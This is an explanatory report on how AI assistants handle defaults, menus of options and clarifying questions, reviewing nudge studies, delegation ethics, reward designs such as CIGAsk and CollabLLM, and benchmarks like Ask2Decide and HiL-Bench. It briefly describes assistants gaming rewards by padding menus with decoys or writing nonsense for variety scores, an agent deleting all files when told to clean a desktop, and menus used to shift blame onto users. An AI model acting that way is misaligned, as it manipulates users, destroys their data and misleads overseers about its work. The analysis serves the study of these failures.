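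Taking the default was often sensible because it was the basket with the most prizes, and the models that always took it earned about as much as people did. Suggestions were more harmful. When the game began by suggesting a randomly chosen basket, people picked it 37% of the time and the models 62–99% of the time. GPT-4o matched people's earnings without suggestions, but with these early suggestions it earned at least 13 points less than people, who averaged 172.

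Those models are very old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online supermarket to choose between two products in each of six categories. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and operated the website as a person would. The researchers varied which product the shop favoured, so agents that ignored the shop's design would have picked the favoured product half the time.

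| What the shop did | Picked the favoured product, reasoning off | Picked the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected it | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The satisfaction label is less worrying than the preselected box. The user had asked only for groceries for a meal with friends, so a good rating was useful information, and many people would want an agent to act on it, though a dishonest shop could invent the rating. A preselected box is much weaker evidence of quality, so it's harder to justify keeping the preselected product 86% of the time. This weakness may be fixable, since high reasoning reduced the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 84% to 48%, about what chance would produce.

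The wording of a default can matter as much as the choice of model. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) describes seven models playing games about shared resources. In one game, they chose a number from 0 to 30 as the amount to take from a common pool. When the instructions pre-filled a number and added "you may keep it or choose another", the probability of choosing that number rose by 70 percentage points on average. With "select whatever number you prefer", it rose by 42. When the pre-filled number was 26, which none of the standard strategies recommends, GPT-5.4's probability of choosing it ranged from 27% to 88% depending on the wording. The GPT models had their reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to sway. Still, an agent that resists the defaults on one airline's website may follow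 them on another that words them differently.

Agents' own biases also affect what they choose. Matz and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages that 1,000 users already followed. Compared with random picks, it favoured popular pages and covered a narrower range of topics. Giving it a profile of the user reduced its preference for popular pages but narrowed the topics further. These effects were small, and random picks are a high standard for variety, because anyone with consistent tastes would probably choose a narrower range of topics.

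In the experiment with films, books and podcasts, the agent with a profile chose less popular titles than the person did, though from a narrower range of topics than the agent without one. So personalised agents don't always make people's choices more ordinary, but they do tend to keep choosing the same kind of thing. Someone who watches thrillers most evenings may still want a comedy on Friday, and an agent that always picks the film they are most likely to watch will never suggest one. Matz and colleagues found more narrowing when agents chose items one at a time than when they chose them together, so an agent picking a month of films should pick them as a set.

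Delegation therefore hides this steering from the user. A traveller who books their own flight can see that the airline has ticked the box for travel insurance. If an agent books it, the website steers the agent, and the user sees only the confirmation. The agent should tell the user which preselected extras it kept and why, and what it rejected, for example "I took the $90 flight over a $140 one that leaves at 7 a.m."

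### Which decisions people can hand over

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends delegation in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). He argues that people have limited time and attention, and that relying on an expert or a default is often a sensible way to save both. He considers it a kind of paternalism to insist that people choose when they would rather not, because it overrides what they want. He suggests asking people whether they want to choose. An assistant could ask, "Shall I pick, or do you want to see three options?"

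Sunstein also thinks people should sometimes choose for themselves, for example when they would learn from it, or when whoever would choose for them is ignorant or self-interested. His argument for choosing on people's behalf therefore works well for an assistant that knows the user and earns nothing from the choice, but much less well for one whose owner profits from particular hotels.

Other philosophers think choosing has a value that a good result can't replace. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon gives the example of buying a present for one's partner. The present is partly meant to reflect the giver's own feelings, so it would lose something if an expert chose it, even if the expert chose better. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop judgment only by using it. Sunstein can accept both points for some decisions. The disagreement is about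 how many decisions are like choosing a present, and choosing a seat on a flight surely isn't one of them.

Some people do hand over personal decisions to AI assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations between Claude and its users from December 2025, looking for ones that could distort someone's view of reality, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

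In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for people to send, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Users repeatedly asked what to say and seemed to send the text with little or no change. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their complaint was close to Scanlon's point about the gift, because even a well-written message can fail if it doesn't come from the sender.

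Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their values in only 0.018% of conversations. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant. The researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that people enjoy something they will later regret, or that many of them really do want to defer.

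A menu doesn't necessarily leave a personal decision to the user. Someone who picks from three break-up messages is still sending the assistant's words, and may not have decided whether to break up. OpenAI's Spec gives the example of a user who asks whether to leave a partner. In the approved reply, the assistant tells the user that only they can decide and asks when things started to change. The Spec marks the reply "Time for you to move on to bigger and better things" as a violation. An open question suits this case better than a menu, because the user needs to work out what they think before any options can help.

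### Menus that shift the blame

An assistant can also leave people with decisions they aren't equipped to make. Suppose a user describes chest pain spreading down the left arm, and the assistant offers three options: call an ambulance, see a doctor tomorrow, or rest and wait. The user asked because they couldn't judge the symptoms, so the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance, even though offering a choice may seem more respectful.

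Less urgent cases are easier to miss. Suppose 100 small-business owners ask how to back up their customer records. The assistant's pick would be right for 95 of them, but only 60 would pick correctly from a menu of technical plans. Offering the menu raises the number with a bad plan from 5 to 40, and the company behind the assistant can say that all 40 chose their own plans. The garden hose conversation has the same problem, since the record shows that the customer confirmed the cancellation and it would be easy to blame them for it.

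Companies have tried similar defences. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument, saying that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the website against another, and ordered the airline to pay him.

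Responsibility for a decision can also be painful in itself. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar (2009) interviewed American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had generally made the decision themselves, described more distress about it than the French parents, whose doctors had made it. The two countries differ in many other ways, but in experiments where people imagined facing the same choice, they also felt worse when they had to make it themselves.

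People should still make such decisions themselves, but an assistant shouldn't present a menu and then withhold its opinion. If it thinks one option is much better, it should say so. If it thinks an option is dangerous, it should either leave that option out and explain why or include it with a clear warning.

Often the assistant can ask about only what the user can judge. For the backup, it could ask whether losing a day's records would be a nuisance or a disaster, which the owner can answer without knowing anything about servers. It could then choose a plan and explain why it fits. If the plan later fails for a technical reason, nobody can claim that the owner picked it.

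## Training an assistant to offer options well

A developer can write instructions about when to ask and which options to offer, but most of an assistant's habits come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a person or program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Whether the assistant guesses, asks or offers options depends heavily on what the reward measures.

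### Why ratings of single replies teach guessing

Developers often base rewards on which of two possible next replies people prefer after reading a conversation. For the flight to London, a rater might compare "I've booked the $90 ticket" with a menu of three tickets. The rater may prefer the booking because it looks finished, while the menu leaves them with a choice to make and its benefit would come in a later reply that they never see.

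Suppose 100 people rate these two replies, and 60 of them want the cheapest ticket. Those 60 prefer the booking because it is exactly right for them. Even if the other 40 all prefer the menu, the booking wins by 60 to 40. Training therefore teaches the model to guess, although the menu would have led all 100 people to the right ticket.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed letting the conversation continue before raters judge the opening reply. Each rater answers the question, reads the model's next reply, and then decides whether they got what they wanted. The researchers count how many raters each opening reply satisfies, so the menu now wins by 100 to 60. Ties go to the direct answer because it takes less of the user's time.

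They tested this with users simulated by language models, on short factual questions that often had several valid readings. Across three small models, training this way matched the users' intended answers better than training with a reward based on ratings of single replies, by 4.4 to 5.6 F1 points.

Those models asked a question every time, though. A version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for choosing at random with the same share of direct answers. The method taught models much more about writing good questions than about when to ask them.

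### Simulating the rest of the conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward for a reply on more of the conversation that follows it. For each candidate reply, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The researchers score the whole conversation on whether it achieved the user's goal, add a rating of how interactive the assistant was, and subtract a penalty for length. The candidate's reward is the average score over several simulated continuations.

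In one of their examples, a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also put everything in lower case and deleted common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another asked which word-splitting tool the user wanted. A language model judging only the helpfulness of each reply rated the code higher. Both replies scored zero on a check for correct code, since the first was wrong and the second contained no code. After two or three more simulated turns, the question earned a much higher reward because the user's answers led to a correct function.

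The resulting model, based on the small Llama-3.1-8B, passed 13% of coding tasks, compared with 11% for the same model prompted to ask follow-up questions. In a conversational test it hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. About 57% of CollabLLM users rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% of people who used the untrained model. CollabLLM users also finished about 10% faster than people with the untrained model and 16% faster than people with the prompted model, which often asked needless questions. CollabLLM's extra questions seem to have saved people time, although some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

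### CIGAsk: rewarding a question for what the answer adds

A reward for a conversation's final result doesn't show which clarifying question helped. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that scores each clarifying question separately. The method's main test uses PACIFIC, a collection of questions about companies' financial reports. About 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous.

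In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table listed figures for 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked for "more context", the user restated the question, and the model gave a wrong figure. When the CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, the user said 2019, and the model answered correctly.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 example conversations that included clarifying questions. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model tried each task five times and could ask up to three questions per attempt. GPT-4o played the user. It knew what the user meant but had instructions not to reveal any figures. The reward had three parts:

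- A score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one.
- A score for each question, based on its counterfactual information gain. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply and once with that reply removed. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, which the researchers multiply by 0.3.
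- A bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and a penalty of 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
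| Fine-tuned on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the bonus | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

Imitating examples improved the model's answers but never led it to ask questions. It learned to ask mainly because of the bonus, and the information-gain reward made its questions more useful. When it asked, its answers scored 0.768 with that reward and 0.700 without it.

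The CIGAsk model still asks too often. In 1,000 requests like those in PACIFIC, it would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary. The bonus may be partly responsible. If a model assigns probability p to a request being ambiguous, the average bonus is 0.3 × (2p − 1) for asking and −0.3 × p for answering, so asking has the higher average bonus whenever p exceeds one third. But Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same method, asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774, so the bonus doesn't force a model to ask this often.

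The answer score fell to 0.607 when Li and colleagues had the model under training estimate the probabilities instead of the frozen copy. In that setup, the standard for a good question shifted every time the model changed. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so small differences between them may be chance.

### DiscoverLLM: helping users find out what they want

CIGAsk assumes that the user can answer if asked, but someone who wants an essay with "a unique tone" may not know what tone they mean. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models on simulated users who discover what they want by reacting to what the assistant shows them.

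The researchers start with an existing work, such as a poem about a cat. A language model lists the poem's features and arranges them in a tree from general to specific, so that "an animal" leads to "a pet" and then to "a cat". At first, the simulated user can ask only for the general features. If the assistant asks "What kind of pet?", a user who hasn't yet discovered that they want a cat can't give a useful answer. But if the assistant offers a draft about a cat, or asks specifically about one, the user recognises the idea and can request it from then on. A near miss, such as a dog, counts towards the discovery but doesn't guarantee it.

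A reply earns one point for each wish it helps the user discover and loses up to one point for being too long. Kim and colleagues used 500 stories, 500 articles, and 500 drawings written as code. They generated five-turn conversations, trained models on the highest-scoring replies, then trained them to prefer high-scoring replies to low-scoring ones. They also gave one model, Qwen3-8B, a final round of reinforcement learning.

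On creative writing, this model's discovery score was 45.2, compared with 39.0 for the same model prompted to help users explore and 35.2 for the original model. The score leaves out wishes that every model uncovered or that none did. The trained model wrote about a third less text than the prompted one. But the trained model's finished pieces satisfied only 33.7% of users' most specific wishes, compared with 30.8% for the prompted model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method didn't improve discovery in technical writing, perhaps because the model unnecessarily varied the conventions that articles follow.

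CollabLLM scored 37.3 on creative writing, slightly below the Llama model it was built on, because it mostly asked questions that these users couldn't answer. The comparison is partly circular because Kim and colleagues designed the users to respond better to concrete possibilities than to open questions, so a model that offers possibilities should score higher.

In a better test, Kim and colleagues had 75 real people each write with one of three assistants. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated their satisfaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted one. With about 25 people per group, the difference between DiscoverLLM and the untrained model is roughly one person. The participants' comments are more informative. People disliked the prompted model's delay in starting work. Some said that DiscoverLLM "anticipated" what they were thinking,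 while others found its options overwhelming or too standard.

An assistant can also offer options too often. After Qwen3-8B was trained only to imitate the best replies, a language-model judge rated its interactivity at 90 out of 100, but its discovery score was 34.9, below the prompted model's. It kept offering new possibilities when it should have developed one the user liked. This is a reason to be wary of CollabLLM's reward, which includes a similar rating of interactivity.

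The simulated user's tree is fixed before the conversation starts, so the model can't earn points by talking the user into something new. But real people may come to want something because the assistant suggested it, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't cover this. So a model can't learn from this reward to avoid steering real people.

### Rewarding a whole set of options

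An assistant that offers options also needs good ones. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to write several different answers in one reply and rewarded it for the number that were correct. If only one answer is right, the model scores 1 when the list includes it and 0 otherwise. This score equals the menu value when the other options are worthless and the user always finds the right one.

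On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be plausible, sets of three from the model with the new training contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average. Sampling a conventionally trained model three times produced 0.62, and prompting that model for three diagnoses at once produced 0.67. However, the first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time with the new training, compared with 50% for the conventional model, so a developer who sometimes wants a list and sometimes a single best guess may need to train for both. On programming tasks, the first answer improved too, from 29% correct to 49%.

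"Different" also needs a careful definition. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their code was structured differently. In one of their examples, two of the three "different" programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, so offering both would not give a user a real choice.

A single score for the whole set doesn't show how much each option contributed to it. *SPIRAL* (2026) describes a way to divide the credit by comparing the average value of the sets that include an option with the average value of all the sets. The three bars from the earlier example show how this works. Bars A and B were lively, bar C was quiet, and 60% of users wanted a lively night.

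| Bar | Value if offered alone | Average value of the pairs it appears in | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 8.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 6.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| C | 4.2 | 9.3 | +0.7 |

Training on the value of each bar alone would teach the model to suggest A and B. But a good menu needs C, and training on credit from the pairs would encourage the model to include it.

Some researchers reward variety directly, but a model can get that reward by writing nonsense. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) therefore multiplies the scores for quality and variety instead of adding them. Suppose a silly slogan scores 0.1 for quality and 1 for variety, while a good but familiar one scores 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for variety. The silly slogan would win if the scores were added (1.1 to 1.0), but the good one wins when they are multiplied (0.16 to 0.10). *Forty Shades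 of Blue* is stricter and gives a response no reward for variety unless its quality exceeds a threshold set for that prompt.

### A reward for menus

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose among answering directly, answering several interpretations of a request at once, and asking a question. Their reward is the accuracy of the answer the user ends up with, minus a penalty for each question and each word in the final answer. They give the model both penalties before it responds.

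Their reward is close to what an assistant needs for menus. Replacing the accuracy score with the value of what the user chooses gives:

Reward = U(θ, x) − r × (words read and written) − d × (time spent waiting for replies)

Here θ is what the user wants, x is the option they pick or the action the assistant takes for them, and r and d are the penalties for effort and delay. This formula is constructed from Berant and colleagues' reward and the menu value. None of these researchers trained a model on it.

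The model has to be able to act directly during training, or it would learn to show a menu for everything. For the non-refundable flight, acting is worth 20 points on average, while the menu is worth 90 if reading it takes away 6 points and waiting takes away 4.

The average is important here because a lucky guess scores higher than a menu. With a user who wants the cheapest ticket, acting scores 100 and the menu scores 90. If a developer trained the model on the best conversation with each simulated user, 60 out of 100 examples would be lucky guesses. Berant and colleagues avoid this by averaging the reward over all the readings of a request, finding the sequence of actions with the highest average, and then selecting example conversations that follow it.

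The developer also has to simulate how users choose. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) uses a standard formula in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, users pick them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Because these simulated users sometimes make mistakes, the model learns that merely listing a bad option can do harm. But in this formula, adding an option never makes another one more popular, so decoys don't work on these users and the model wouldn't learn to avoid them. A developer worried about decoys would have to include simulated users who fall for them.

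### How the rewards fail

A booking site already records which suggestions people accept, so it may be tempted to use a simpler reward that gives the assistant a point whenever a user takes the ticket it recommends. The assistant could then earn more points by finding better tickets, but also by surrounding an ordinary ticket with terrible ones, which exploits the decoy effect.

The menu reward gives less credit for this trick, because padding takes time to read and adds nothing to the value of what the user gets. The reward works better still if the developer subtracts regret, the gap between the user's result and the best one available. If the assistant lists bar A with two bars that nobody would like, the result is worth 6.8, while A and C together are worth 9.6, so the padded menu has a regret of 2.8. Calculating regret requires knowing what users wanted before they saw the list, which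 is possible only with simulated users. For real customers, a site could check how many later change their booking or get a refund. None of these studies tested whether such a reward prevents padded menus.

Rewarding information gain can teach a model to ask questions that make no difference to its answer, such as whether the user is visiting family or friends. CIGAsk reduces this problem by counting only information that makes the correct answer more likely. But because it measures the gain on a logarithmic scale, it can still favor the less useful reply. A reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 5% scores 1.61, while one that raises it from 45% to 90% scores only 0.69, although the second is far more likely to lead to a right answer. Li and colleagues' separate reward for the final answer helps to correct this. *AgentAsk* (2025), which deals with teams of AI agents,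 similarly rewards a question only if it removes uncertainty from the work that follows. *IntentRL* (2026) directly penalizes questions that repeat earlier ones, stray from the topic or restate the user's request.

If simulated users patiently answer every question and never give up or say "I don't know", a model has little reason to stop asking. A length penalty helps, but CollabLLM's stops growing once it reaches 1 point, so in a long enough conversation extra questions add no further penalty. The penalties in Berant and colleagues' reward keep growing. Their trained model asked fewer questions when the penalty for questions rose, and less often answered several interpretations of a request at once when the penalty for words rose.

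Making simulated users less obliging also helps. In CIGAsk, GPT-4o played the user and had to reply in under 20 words and push back if a question was vague. The simulated user still has to be competent. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In a check of eight cases, the small model stated the user's real intention only once. A 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right and produced nearly the same score as GPT-4o. Simulated users also differ from people in ways that a better prompt may not fix.

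Penalizing questions creates the opposite problem, because a model can avoid the penalty by always guessing. *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that help people with tasks, penalizes a wrong guess more than a needless question. The robot scores 1 if it acts without asking when no question was needed, and −1 if it does so when one was. A needed question scores 1 − c, where c is the penalty for asking, and a needless one scores −c. If p is the probability that a question is needed, asking scores p − c on average and acting scores 1 − 2p. The robot should therefore ask when p exceeds (1 + c)/3, which is 40% if c is 0.2.

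That would be far too risky for a non-refundable ticket, where the assistant should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. The same formula gives that cut-off only if the penalty for a wrong guess is 22 instead of 1. A developer should therefore vary the penalty with the stakes during training.

CIGAsk provides the best evidence that penalising an assistant for failing to ask when it should works. When its reward bonus was removed, the share of ambiguous requests that prompted a question fell from 87% to 17%. But this kind of reward needs someone to label which requests are ambiguous. Another approach is to let simulated users correct the assistant's guess and then penalise the assistant for the correction. The assistant would have a reason to state its assumption, because users can't correct a guess they don't notice.

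### Training compared with prompting and calculation

Prompting takes the least effort, and it sometimes works. It helped Qwen3-8B uncover more of what users wanted in creative writing, but made Llama-3.1-8B slightly worse at this, because Llama asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

Prompted models have also been bad at adjusting to numerical penalties. When Berant and colleagues raised the penalty for asking a question from 0 to 20 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, rising from 24% of the time to about 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should have, falling from 34% to 22%, but it gave several answers at once too often. Current models may do better. Berant and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 9B, which then earned an average reward of 54.3 on ambiguous questions about financial reports, compared with 33.0 when they only prompted it to reason about the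 penalties and 45.5 when it always asked.

Another option is to calculate the value of information before each message without training the model further, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did in their simulated kitchen. Even without any example users in its prompt, their system beat the model trained to ask questions. It also asked one-eleventh as many questions as an agent that always asked, and performed as well. But it has to simulate users' replies before it sends anything. Training does most of this computation in advance. CIGAsk took about 22 hours to train on eight H100 chips, and the trained model can decide whether to ask without simulating the conversation.

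Calculation is easier to adapt than training when circumstances change. If an airline starts allowing free changes, a developer can update one number, whereas a trained model may keep asking as if every ticket were final. Berant and colleagues' model avoids some of this rigidity because it takes the charges as an input, and it responded sensibly to charges it hadn't seen in training.

The trained models in these studies had 9 billion parameters or fewer, apart from the one in the kitchen comparison, so the studies don't show how much a leading model would gain from the same training. A company that builds a travel assistant on someone else's model often can't retrain it, but it could use prompting for everyday requests and reserve the slower calculation for purchases the user can't undo.

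## Testing whether an assistant offers options well

Developers need to test whether an assistant offers options at the right moment, whether the options are good, and whether it steers people towards some of them. A single score can't cover all three, because an assistant can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it might offer a good selection of tickets to someone who had already named the flight they wanted, or offer hotels at the right moment but list only ones that pay its owner commission.

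### Whether it asks at the right moment

A test of whether an assistant asks at the right times should include complete requests as well as vague ones. If every request is vague and the score is how often the assistant asks, an assistant that always asks scores 100%. If the tester adds a complete version of each request and scores the share of right decisions, that assistant gets 50%, and so does one that never asks. The two versions should describe the same task, or a model could pass by learning, for example, that shopping requests are usually vague.

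*CLEAT* (2026) reports that a trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and made the right decision on about 84% of all requests. Other methods that asked about vague requests equally often differed substantially in how many decisions they got right.

The tester also has to decide what counts as asking. Wen and colleagues sorted their research agents' replies into those that asked a question, those that stated an assumption and carried on, and those that showed no sign of noticing a gap. A test of offering options needs a fourth group for replies that do so, since a reply with three finished drafts is neither a question nor a guess.

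*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 48 tasks, each written in one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, attempted them in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). When the goal was unclear, agents finished the task 57 percentage points less often than with full instructions. When the constraints were unclear, they finished almost as often, but the share of runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 points.

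Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so the researchers estimated what answers would have been worth by substituting results from the same agent's runs with full instructions. They estimated that answers would have rescued unfinished work but prevented few broken constraints. An agent without a goal has an obvious reason to stop and ask, but an agent that was never told about a rule can break it without seeing any reason to ask. Marking the agent down for this is somewhat unfair, but a user would still suffer the result. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so a developer should test the finished product rather than rely on results for the model alone.

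### Whether it asks about the right things

An assistant can ask at the right moment and still ask about something that doesn't matter. Ask2Decide, which Tang and colleagues released in November 2026, tests for this with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows a few facts that the records lack. A solver, which is software that finds the best plan mathematically, calculates how much worse the agent's plan could be without each fact.

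The researchers also included facts that seem important but don't change the best plan. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles, and vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the first deadline changes the best plan, because that plan brings vehicle 2 back in time anyway. A fact can even affect the user's profit without being worth asking about. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same.

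The agent had been told that its first plan would count. The table gives that plan's results with a simulated operator, which the researchers had adjusted to reply like a person.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Relevant facts learned | Look-alike facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
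| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable, so they could solve most of these problems but didn't find out enough of those facts on their own. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of the look-alikes, so their questions only weakly favored relevant facts. That preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

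The test is harder than real life because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" learns nothing. Without this rule, an agent could collect every fact with one question. But a real dispatcher would probably answer, "Yes, vehicle 1 has to be back by ten," so agents might do better with real people than these figures suggest. Each model also attempted each task only once.

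Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which hid most of the differences in how well they had asked questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 with revisions, on a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is an unworkable one. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. A test of how well an assistant asks questions should therefore score its first plan, especially if the assistant buys non-refundable tickets.

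### Simulated users are too helpful

To see how people answer an agent, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, participants often said only that it was wrong, leaving out the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies. A language model with an ordinary prompt left it out in 7%.

This matters for other benchmarks because many of them use language models with ordinary prompts to play the user. If the simulated user gives the answer when it rejects a guess, the agent can fix its work and will look better than it would with people. Some of the evidence for acting first has this weakness. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, for example, REVOIR could halve its questions partly because a simulated user corrected its mistakes. A bare "no" still narrows a choice of three tickets to two, but the agent learns very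 little from it when a delivery schedule could be wrong in a dozen ways.

However, the effect on Ask2Decide's final scores was small. It ended with an unworkable plan in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the ordinary simulated operator, a gap that could easily be chance. Its first plans failed more often with the simulated operator (48% of sessions) than with people (33%). The participants were also working from notes in unfamiliar fields, so real dispatchers might explain more.

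In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, each playing the customer in tasks from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The study covered 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave complete information early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also tended to rate the agent too highly, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic users.

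A developer can't fix this by subtracting a few points from every score, because simulated users make an agent look worse than it is on some tasks and better on others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same agent succeeded in 67% to 76% of τ-bench's shopping tasks, depending on which model played the customer. When a sample of the tasks was tried with American participants, the agent succeeded with 31% of them on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, but with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English (39% against 51%), and simulated users were a poorer guide to its performance with the African American Vernacular English speakers. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is very old, but a newer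 agent doesn't make the simulated customers more lifelike.

### Benchmarks for coding agents

Much of the recent work on clarification concerns code, where a program can check the result. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) tests agents on 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions added. Its score, Ask-F1, combines the share of gaps the agent resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%.

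Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17%. Neither model solved more than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask. Newer models have replaced both, but another result probably still applies. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the written request. So even an agent that should ask early needs to inspect its environment first, because many gaps aren't visible in the request.

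SWE-Clar (October 2026) tests newer models. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the freelance jobs after questioning the simulated client, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate rose from 49% to 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start, so its questions had uncovered only some of the missing requirements. The researchers also quizzed a separate copy of each agent about what the client wanted, which helps developers distinguish an agent that misunderstood the job from one that understood it but wrote bad code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (August 2026) similarly scores understanding, planning and code separately.

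Neither HiL-Bench nor SWE-Clar can show whether an agent avoids asking questions when it has all the information it needs, because every task in both has something missing. Li and colleagues' instructions also tell the agent to ask. HiL-Bench does, however, penalise irrelevant questions. *LHAW* (February 2026), a benchmark of long tasks, measures the improvement per question, which gives a developer some idea of whether the interruptions were worthwhile.

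### What OpenAI's Model Spec Evals measure

OpenAI reports its Model Spec eval results for five broad sections, with no separate figure for how well its models follow the guideline about clarifying questions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three per point. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as following the Spec. Anyone can run the tests for a single point using the filters described in OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* documentation, but two or three prompts would give little evidence of when a model asks clarifying questions.

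The prompts also leave out images and agents, so they miss some of the cases where asking matters most, such as the blurry photo of a pill bottle, or the Spec's example of an agent that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI gives that risk as a reason to ask clarifying questions.

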